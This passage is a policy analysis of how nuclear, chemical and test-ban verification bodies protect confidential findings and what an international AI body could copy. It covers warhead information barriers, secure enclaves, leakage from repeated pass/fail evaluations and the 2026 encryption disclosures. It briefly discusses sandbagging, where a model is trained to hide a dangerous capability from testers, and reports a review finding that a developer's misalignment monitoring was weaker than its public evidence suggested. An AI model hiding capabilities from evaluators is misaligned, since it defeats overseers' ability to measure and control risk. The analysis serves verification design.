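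Britain and Norway started a similar project in 2007 and built a device together. Norway's part was important because it has no nuclear weapons, and neither would most members of a universal body. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the two countries used a radioactive source in place of a warhead so that a mistake could not expose a real secret. They held a second exercise in 2010 to study how the host's security measures affected inspectors, according to UKNI (2012), their joint initiative.

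The host and the inspector both have to trust the device that takes the measurement. The host worries that it secretly stores or transmits the measurement, and the inspector worries that it will show a green light whatever is in the container. Each has reason to doubt a device supplied by the other. The inspector also cannot take the device home to examine it after it has measured a real warhead, because it might still hold secret data.

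One partial solution is to build several identical copies of the measuring device. With ten copies, the inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes the other nine apart. A host that had tampered with one copy would have a one in ten chance of going undetected. If it had tampered with two, the inspector would be certain to take at least one of them apart. This works only if the inspector can recognise tampering, which is hard in a modern chip with billions of components. The researchers Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser therefore built a detector around a processor from the 1970s, which is much simpler and whose designers had no reason to build in a way to cheat at warhead inspections.

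A lump of plutonium with the right composition and mass would pass the three tests without being a warhead. A device could instead compare each item with a recording of a genuine warhead, but it would have to store that secret recording, and the inspector would need proof that the recorded warhead was real.

In 2014 Glaser and two colleagues proposed a way to avoid storing the recording. The host secretly preloads a set of detectors with counts that are the inverse of the pattern a genuine warhead would produce. When neutrons pass through a matching item, the new counts add to the preloaded ones, and every detector ends up at the same total apart from random variation. A different item leaves an uneven pattern. The inspector decides which set of detectors to use with which item, so the host can't prepare a special set for a fake. A later laboratory test with non-nuclear objects supported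 the idea. However, the method protects the secret only if the host is honest, because the uneven pattern from a fake shows how it differs from the real warhead.

No arms control treaty yet relies on an information barrier to check warheads, and the prospects for one are poor. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that the last arms control treaty between the two largest nuclear powers has expired without a replacement. For now, diplomats are practising in exercises such as a workshop run by Mayhew and colleagues, which brought together 25 people from every UN regional group and included a simulated negotiation on verifying warheads.

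### What exists for AI and what is only designed

An AI body would usually have to protect both the developer's model weights and the testers' questions. A developer that knew the questions could train the model to give harmless answers to them. Warhead inspectors don't need to keep their test secret, because it does no harm if the host knows what the detector measures.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) argues that the main difficulties of verifying AI treaties through chips would be no worse than those governments managed in nuclear arms control, provided that somebody first develops secure ways to inspect the chips without exposing what they are processing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines how to do this under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for instance that intelligence agencies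 and armed forces would be using the computers.

| Method | Main secrets it could protect | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on the developer's premises or by remote access | Weights | In use |
| Secure enclaves in commercial chips | Weights and test questions | On sale, with small trials for AI testing |
| Narrow-purpose verification hardware | Details of a data centre's work | Design |
| Jointly verified data centre | Weights, test questions and other data | Design |

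American and British government institutes have tested unreleased models since 2024. Testing on the developer's premises resembles managed access at a chemical plant, because the weights stay on site and the testers see only the model's answers. Remote access can protect the weights in much the same way. But the testers still learn how to make the model do something dangerous, which is the part of the finding most useful to an attacker. The developer may also be able to record the testers' questions.

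A secure enclave could solve the second problem. It is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. It also produces a signed record of the program it is running, which both sides can check. The non-profit organisation OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, using GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in. The trial showed that the procedure could work, but it involved no valuable secret that anyone would try to steal.

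Commercial enclaves are a weak basis for a treaty because the host has the machine in its own building. In 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses cheap equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from leading enclaves. A cloud provider can reduce this risk by guarding its server rooms, but in a treaty inspection the people guarding the room might be the attackers.

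Harack and colleagues propose equipping data centres with narrow-purpose verification hardware that both sides could examine more thoroughly. A device with only one job can be much simpler than an AI chip, and so easier to check. It might, for example, record a short digital fingerprint of the work passing through a group of chips. The fingerprint does not show what the work was, but the operator cannot later substitute different work without producing a different fingerprint.

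The other half of the scheme is a data centre, perhaps in a neutral country, that rival states have verified together and that would run only programs they had agreed on. An operator could send it an encrypted sample of past work. The centre would check the sample against its fingerprint, test whether the work had followed the rules and release only the result. The data centre would be a large information barrier, and the parties would again have to trust the same device. They could buy its chips at random from ordinary stock so that a manufacturer would not know which ones to alter, but this would not protect against a flaw built into every chip of that type.

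Harack and colleagues conclude that rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. That timeline seems plausible for the technology. It is less certain that rival governments would let one another's engineers inspect the equipment closely enough, and the warhead projects suggest that working prototypes don't guarantee an agreement.

### A single answer about a dangerous model

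Baker gives the example of a rule that training must stop once a model reaches a certain level of skill at cyberattacks. Suppose an AI body has agreed with a developer on a secret test of 200 hacking tasks and a danger threshold of 120. The developer records a fingerprint of the model and sends the encrypted weights to a secure computer. The body sends the encrypted tasks. The computer runs the test, deletes the weights and tasks, and releases a one-word result, which is "yes" if the model solved at least 120 tasks and "no" otherwise. Here the model solved 131, so the result is "yes".

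The body doesn't learn the score, the weights or the method used to solve any task. But an information barrier can't hide what its answer implies. The answer rules out every score from 0 to 119, which is 120 of the 201 possible scores, and shows that the developer has a model worth testing. Rivals would learn a great deal from the answer if they had thought there was only a 1% chance that anyone had reached this level.

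Further questions reveal much more. If the body can change the threshold, it can find the exact score by repeatedly dividing the remaining range:

| Question | Answer | Scores still possible |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100? | Yes | 100–200 |
| At least 150? | No | 100–149 |
| At least 125? | Yes | 125–149 |
| At least 137? | No | 125–136 |
| At least 131? | Yes | 131–136 |
| At least 134? | No | 131–133 |
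| At least 132? | No | 131 |

Seven yes-or-no questions are enough here, and eight would be enough for any score. The answers to *k* such questions can distinguish at most 2ᵏ possibilities, so each extra question can double that number.

Fixing the threshold does not stop the leak if the body can choose the tasks. It could submit a test with a single task and learn whether the model can do it. After 200 such tests, it would have a complete list of the model's successes and failures, which is much more useful to an attacker than the total score.

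Even repeating an identical test can leak information, because models don't always give the same answer. A model with a 65% chance of solving each task, independently of the others, would reach the threshold of 120 solved tasks in about 94% of runs, while one with a 60% chance would reach it in only about 53%. A mixture of "yes" and "no" answers would therefore show that the model was close to the threshold. Regular tests during training would also reveal roughly when the model crossed it, and so how fast the developer was progressing.

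The developer can also learn from repeated answers. If it sees each result, it can adjust the model and resubmit it until the answer changes to "no", perhaps by teaching the model to hide its ability instead of removing it. Harack and colleagues list such deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, among the open-ended challenges of evaluating models. A body that receives only a one-word answer has very little evidence to detect it.

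The best protection is to settle the tasks, the threshold and the number of tests before testing starts. The computer could also store its answer for each model's fingerprint and repeat that answer if anyone asks again. But changing one of the model's billions of weights would produce a new fingerprint, so the limit on tests would have to apply to each developer over a period of time. A single limit would also have to cover every organisation allowed to test the model, since two regulators with four questions each could find the exact score if they coordinated.

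## Testing each mechanism against AI findings

Some AI findings can't be reduced to a yes or a no. An engineer needs a description of a security flaw to repair it, and an incident report is of little use unless it explains what happened. An AI body would therefore need rules on who may read such findings. Several authors have suggested parts of the IAEA, OPCW and CTBTO that it could copy.

### Proposals drawn from the three bodies

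In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme, without taking a side on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". Krawec rates the feasibility of a public database of news reports, company announcements, research papers and chip shipments as high, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Krawec rates voluntary reporting by developers as medium and a confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data centre as low, because only an international body with the power to demand the inventory could collect it.

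Starting with public information is attractive because nobody has to trust anyone else with a secret. The database could also help check confidential declarations later. The IAEA compares a state's declarations with inspectors' measurements and what analysts find elsewhere, so a false declaration has to agree with both to go undetected. But public sources contain few of the findings that most need protection, such as unpublished security flaws. Public information can also become sensitive when combined. For example, chip shipments, building permits and electricity use might together show where a country's armed forces do their computing.

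Krawec suggests that developers could voluntarily publish incident reports, known cases of misuse and specific results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The red-teaming results could include elicitation details, which a public reporting scheme would have to leave out.

Krawec expects developers to submit hardware inventories more willingly if the inventories stay confidential, as declarations to the IAEA do. Carnegie and Carson's research gives this only limited support, because it concerned what governments told the IAEA about other countries, whereas the owner of a data centre would be reporting on itself.

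*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes a new organisation. The article, published by Uppsala University in June 2026, draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors in 47.4% of cases, compared with 4.9% for bilateral treaties. Institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other directly.

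Andersson Sundén and colleagues would therefore give the new organisation institutions like the OPCW's and a monitoring network like the CTBTO's. The network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with readings that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit when the data showed an anomaly or a member asked them to, and would make routine visits to the most important sites.

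The best idea in Andersson Sundén and colleagues' proposal is that an unexplained jump in computing could automatically trigger an inspection, without an accusation from any government. They argue that governments avoid accusing a violator with a powerful protector, and no OPCW member has ever requested a challenge inspection.

The proposal leaves open how the network would protect its data. CTBTO readings are easy to share because tremors cross borders anyway, but patterns of cloud use come from inside companies and could identify their customers. Every alarm, even a false one, would also reveal something about a company. If the network watched 500 sites and each produced a false alarm once every ten years on average, members would hear of about 50 a year. Each time, they would learn that a particular company had done something unusual, even if it had only launched a product.

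Andersson Sundén and colleagues also point out that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They treat this gap as a recruitment problem, but it is also a problem for confidentiality, because an inspector who had seen inside one laboratory could take a job with its rival at several times the pay. If the AI body copied the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment, it would regularly force inspectors to look for new jobs.

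Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, worries more about enforcement than secrecy. Wasil values the evidence that international inspectors collect, but notes that the IAEA and OPCW depend on governments to act on it. Better confidentiality would not have prevented two past enforcement failures. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran weakened after the United States left it, and when the OPCW suspended Syria's rights in 2021, Russia blocked stronger measures in the UN Security Council.

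Doubts about enforcement matter less for findings that are useful without it. A government that learns of a flaw in its own computers will want to fix it whether or not anyone punishes the party responsible. Wasil acknowledges this benefit and mentions the IAEA's work in spreading information during nuclear emergencies. But a government that expects no action against violators has less reason to expose its own secrets to inspectors.

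### The biological weapons protocol

Governments made a similar calculation about biology in 2001. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but provides no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it with a secret programme that employed more than 50,000 people. From 1995 negotiators in Geneva worked on a protocol to add declarations, visits and an organisation modelled on the OPCW. Like AI, biotechnology was a fast-changing industry with valuable secrets and both civilian and military uses, so the protocol is the closest precedent for applying the OPCW's confidentiality rules to AI.

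By early 2000 the negotiators had nearly finished the confidentiality rules, according to Pearson and Sims (2000), in *Article IV*. Only ten sets of square brackets, which mark disputed wording, remained in the article and its annex. Much of the text followed the OPCW's annex, including a classification system, need-to-know and a Confidentiality Commission, but several rules were stricter:

| Subject | OPCW annex | Draft biological weapons protocol |
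|---|---|---|
| Clearing an employee to see a state's secrets | The state gets 30 days' notice | The state can refuse in writing within 30 days |
| Staff secrecy agreements | Employment plus five years | No time limit |
| Records of access | No period specified | Kept for ten years |
| Start of work | No such condition | No handling of confidential data until members approve the regime |

Pearson and Sims thought the organisation could still work effectively under these rules, but warned that negotiators were beginning to specify too much.

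On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the whole protocol. The US negotiator, Donald Mahley, said no changes to the text could make it acceptable. More than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the negotiations had just backed the text as the basis for an agreement (Pearson, Dando and Sims, *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, 2001). The talks collapsed that summer (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*).

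Later accounts disagree about how much confidentiality was to blame. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the rejection to weak verification in one passage and to concern about proprietary information in another. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) says the negotiations failed partly over commercial confidentiality, defence against biological attack and export controls.

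*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001) gives all of these reasons but emphasizes verification most. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and their number and locations kept changing. Under the protocol, states would have declared only some of their relevant facilities, and inspectors would have visited only some of those. Mahley said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have produced useful, accurate and complete information.

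One objection to visits was that they could expose confidential information. A visitor could have estimated a company's market and profits from the capacity of its equipment, or learned an efficient production method from the layout of a room. Companies would have had to hide a great deal, and inspectors might still have worked out what was hidden. A competitor's government could also have made a false allegation that a company could disprove only by revealing its secrets. Mahley had similar worries about the American biodefence programme, the largest that any participant had described.

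Confidentiality therefore contributed to the protocol's failure but probably did not decide it. The United States supported the Chemical Weapons Convention even though its confidentiality rules were weaker in several respects than those in the draft protocol. According to Mahley, chemical inspections differed because they offered something in return. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable plants, which inspectors can visit regularly.

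There are two reasons for caution about this conclusion. First, a government may prefer to blame technical weakness for a rejection when its real concern is its companies' secrets. Second, confidentiality affects verification, because inspectors can prove less when they are shown less. Pearson and colleagues dismissed the American objections as illogical. James Leonard, a former American ambassador, had told Congress two weeks earlier that completing the protocol would improve American security despite its flaws, according to the introduction to Mahley's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). But even if the American assessment was wrong, a still stricter confidentiality annex would have answered only one of several objections.

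Training the most advanced AI models is more like chemical production than biology in that a country could not easily hide all the facilities involved. It needs large data centres with thousands of advanced chips and a lot of power. Adapting a finished model is more like biology, because it takes far less equipment and could happen in many places. Confidentiality rules are most likely to persuade governments in the case of large-scale training, where a limited disclosure could give real assurance.

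Daley describes how this bargain could still fail. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors see, which leaves doubts about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Daley proposes "filterability", which means designing a monitoring channel to show whether the state is complying without exposing the surrounding secrets. The inspected state must also be able to check what the channel collected, kept and disclosed. Daley accepts that nobody has shown this to work against a hostile state.

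### A weakness in encryption now in use

Monitoring data centres is fairly slow work. A 2026 discovery about encryption shows how the three bodies' rules would apply to a finding that is both urgent and dangerous to share.

Over the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told American officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The officials worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks and protects codes, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government asked the companies to pause this work. One fear was that China might steal it, and the matter stayed secret for months.

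On 2 December the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. They added that there was no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said at a briefing that the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and declined to identify the algorithms affected (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

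OpenAI and Anthropic then confirmed on 5 December that each had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies had consulted the government on what to disclose and when. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), they will not publish their methods and will switch their own systems by mid-2027.

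Different people need different parts of such a finding. A bank needs an instruction to replace its old encryption. The makers of its software need to know which algorithm is weak. Only the few specialists who check the discovery need the method of attack. The table shows who would probably learn each part if a government reported the finding to a body with rules like those of the IAEA, OPCW or CTBTO.

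| Rules applied | First recipients | Later recipients |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | A few secretariat staff see the method | The Board may get specific facts if the Director General thinks it needs them |
| OPCW, if the finding counts as a declaration | Secretariat staff see the method | All members get a redacted version in the next twice-yearly batch |
| OPCW, if it counts as an inspection report | The secretariat and the reporting state see the method | Other members may read a general mention in the yearly report |
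| CTBTO | All signatories get the raw data, including the method, almost at once | The same governments get the secretariat's analysis within days |
| Actual handling in 2026 | American officials hear from the companies over the summer | Britain hears through classified channels, and the public hears in December |

The IAEA's rules would protect the method best, because the reporting state could have the document classified indefinitely. But finding a weakness in encryption would not violate any agreement, so the Director General would lack the usual reason for telling the Board, and most governments might never receive a warning.

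Under the OPCW's rules, how the finding is shared depends on whether the secretariat labels it a declaration or an inspection report. A declaration would reach defenders up to six months late and would also go to every member that might want to exploit it. The secretariat could remove the method from the members' copies, but a skilled attacker could work out where to look from the algorithm's name alone. An inspection report would be safer, but the affected software makers would still have no way to obtain it.

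The CTBTO's rule of equal access would be dangerous here, because any member state could use the raw data to carry out the attack. Its agreements with tsunami-warning centres are a much better model. An AI body could make similar agreements with national cybersecurity agencies and standards organisations that set out who receives urgent technical warnings.

A warning can also leave out the weakness itself. On 2 December the NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to find and remove several encryption methods, without saying that anyone had broken them. Operators could act on this without attackers learning which of the methods, if any, had the newly discovered flaw. A universal body could have sent such an instruction months earlier to all its members, many of whom had no ally to warn them privately.

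Even an instruction of this kind would have risks. Rival laboratories would infer from it that research on encryption was likely to succeed. It could also cause alarm. On the same day that the NSA joined the statement ruling out an immediate and widespread threat, it called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). Cryptocurrency prices plunged during a week of conflicting messages, and an American official had to reassure people that nobody was draining their bank accounts. A notice should state who is at risk and what they should do. Whitehouse did this better by explaining that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

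The more basic problem is that the United States would probably not have told a universal body at all. It shared the finding with Britain through classified channels, whereas a universal body would include China and Russia. With a confidentiality regime, the United States might send an instruction or the name of an algorithm shortly before the public announcement, but it would be unrealistic to expect it to share the method.

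### How exposure grows with the number of readers

The formula behind the leak estimate for the IAEA's reports on Iran also applies to AI findings. If *n* readers each independently have the same chance *p* of leaking a document, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Nobody has measured *p*, so the table uses three invented values, with 0.1% as the main example.

| Readers | Example | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% |
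|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A small secretariat team | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 175 | Five people for each of the IAEA Board's 35 members | 2% | 16% | 83% |
| 1,000 | About five people for each OPCW member | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |

The results depend heavily on *p* and on how long the finding must stay secret. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to use new encryption by the end of 2030, so the method of attack may need to stay secret for about four years. If each reader had a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a single year, the risk of a leak over four years would be about 8% with 20 readers, 50% with 175 and 98% with 1,000.

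A single unreliable reader can add more risk than all the others combined. If just one of the 20 readers worked for a foreign intelligence service and had a 50% chance of passing the document on, the total risk of a leak would rise from 2% to about 51%. Choosing a few readers carefully can therefore matter more than modestly reducing their number. A universal body has limited scope to be selective, because its members expect staff to come from many countries.

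The model also counts only leaks, so it would miss a member government that received the document legitimately and used the method to read other countries' messages. With 190 governments entitled to read the document, the chance that at least one would misuse it is probably much higher than the chance that a typical official would give it to a newspaper.

Other governments could make the same discovery even if the document were kept from them. OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses independently, so a third laboratory could well do the same before 2030. Secrecy can give defenders time to replace old encryption, but they should not count on having until 2030.

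### How the six mechanisms would perform

The encryption case concerns only one of the five kinds of AI finding. The next table rates six mechanisms from the three bodies for all five. A good mechanism protects the finding and still lets the right people use it.

| Mechanism | Computing-power declarations | Evaluation scores | Elicitation details | Security weaknesses | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
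| Classification by the originator | Good | Good until release | Fair | Fair, with an end date | Poor |
| Distribution to all members | Fair, if redacted | Good after release | Dangerous | Dangerous until repaired | Good for short notices |
| Storage on site | Good for detailed records | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Staff secrecy agreements | Fair | Fair | Poor on their own | Fair | Fair |
| Disputes commission | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair |
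| Open sensor data | Fair as a cross-check | No use | No use | No use | Slight |

**Classification by the originator**, the state that supplies the information, works well for a declaration of computing power, because that state would suffer most from a leak and so has good reason to choose a suitable class. It is less reliable for elicitation details, which could harm people everywhere if leaked, because a state that saw little danger to itself might choose too low a class. The secretariat should therefore be able to raise the class.

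Incident reports have the opposite problem, because a government embarrassed by an attack could classify the report highly and keep other likely victims from learning about it. The originator could keep control of the details, but the secretariat should be free to issue a short warning without the originator's consent.

**Distribution to all members** would let governments compare declarations of computing power with their own intelligence, as OPCW members can with chemical declarations. Circulating national totals in broad bands, rather than the address of each data centre, would reveal less but make the declarations harder to check. Daley warns that even a series of narrow reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and data on power use. A government may also store the reports and analyse them years later with better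 AI. Infrequent reports would reduce this risk.

Elicitation details should never go to all members. The OPCW can require a government to lock up a document and name the people who have read it, but neither rule stops that government from using the contents itself. Details of a security weakness should also be withheld from the full membership until its owner has repaired it.

**Storage on site** suits elicitation details best, because the secretariat would have no copy to lose. But the details would be only as secure as the developer's own computers. VandeHei notes that the leading laboratories are responsible for their own security, and American officials evidently doubted that this security would stop China. An AI body might have to inspect a laboratory's security before agreeing to leave dangerous records there.

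Findings about security weaknesses can stay on site if only the developer needs to fix them. Findings about weak encryption have to leave the site, because companies all over the world build that encryption into their products and can't repair flaws they don't know about. Incident reports have to leave the site for much the same reason.

**Staff secrecy agreements** are necessary for every kind of finding but add only modest protection. Elicitation details can stay dangerous for more than five years, so the unlimited term in the draft biological weapons protocol would suit them better than the OPCW's five-year term. For trade secrets, a shorter ban on working for an inspected company's rivals might be more useful than a long secrecy term. But paying a former inspector $500,000 to stay out of the industry for a year would cost as much as employing about four inspectors at the top of the current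 range.

**A disputes commission** acts only after the damage is done. That is acceptable if money can make up for the loss, as it may when a rival obtains a company's unreleased scores, but no remedy can undo the harm once thousands of people have learned a working attack. The OPCW's commission has apparently never decided a case and can't accept one from a company, so an AI body would need to change the design considerably before companies relied on it.

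**Open sensor data**, such as satellite images and electricity measurements, can help to show that a large data centre exists and is busy, so governments could check part of a declaration without entering the building. The data can't show what the computers are doing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses in their database that banned interference with this kind of outside observation, all in bilateral nuclear treaties, and they recommend such a ban for a multilateral AI treaty too. It would be easy to adopt because it requires no new disclosure.

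### Companies hold most of the evidence

States own or can closely control nearly all the material that the IAEA and OPCW worry about most. In AI, private companies usually make the findings first and decide what outsiders see. Two disputes from October 2026 show why this difference matters for a confidentiality regime.

Anthropic argued in a report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which its models pursue goals nobody intended, was low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. METR had also seen examples that the public version left out, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the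 public evidence suggested.

An accurate document can mislead readers if it leaves out material that would have changed their minds. This is a serious objection to copying the OPCW's practice of sending members redacted declarations. Someone outside the company should read the full version and announce whether the missing material makes the conclusion stronger or weaker, as METR did. The announcement would not have to reveal the material itself. A universal body could give this job to a panel of cleared members from rival countries, like the one that could have reviewed the OPCW's Douma evidence.

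In the other dispute, OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

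The public evidence does not show who was right. But employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, even if their employer has acted fairly. The three researchers said they feared that the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. An AI body would depend on employees because they know which tests failed and which records to ask for.

The OPCW's dispute with Henderson and Whelan involved its own inspectors, and it at least had rules on who could authorise a disclosure. An AI treaty would also have to cover the employees of inspected companies. It could name the inspectors they may speak to and the secure system they should use, and forbid companies from punishing anyone for using it. A company could still discipline an employee who sent the same information to a newspaper or a competitor.

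### The missing rule

Some differences between AI and the older fields are manageable. Deadlines can speed up clearances and warnings, and a treaty can let companies bring complaints themselves. Easy copying and dangerous content are harder to handle, but an AI body can keep the most dangerous findings on site and limit who can read them. The lack of an agreed limit on AI is a greater obstacle, because all three confidentiality regimes depend on having a rule for inspectors to verify.

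The rule defines what inspectors can ignore. OPCW inspectors, for example, may not record anything unrelated to the convention. Without a similar rule for AI, a company could not show that a piece of equipment was irrelevant, and the secretariat would have no firm basis for refusing requests from a curious government. Need-to-know restrictions would also be almost meaningless, because nobody would have decided what the body needs to find out.

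Daley gives an example of a rule that would be narrow enough. The United States and China would have to declare every training run above a set amount of computation before starting it. Inspectors would need records of how much computing the chips had done, but not the model's test scores, its training methods or the prompts that made it do something dangerous. The rule could become outdated as developers learned to get more from less computation, but until then it would give companies a clear reason to withhold everything else.

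Wasil, Barnett and colleagues expect governments to accept more transparency if they think AI is more dangerous. That seems right, but governments would still have to work out which facts inspectors need. After a frightening incident, governments might demand far more information than a secretariat could protect.

Warnings about security flaws are a partial exception, since governments can agree to exchange them without agreeing on any limit to AI. Need-to-know can then be applied in practice, because a person needs the warning if they have a system to repair.
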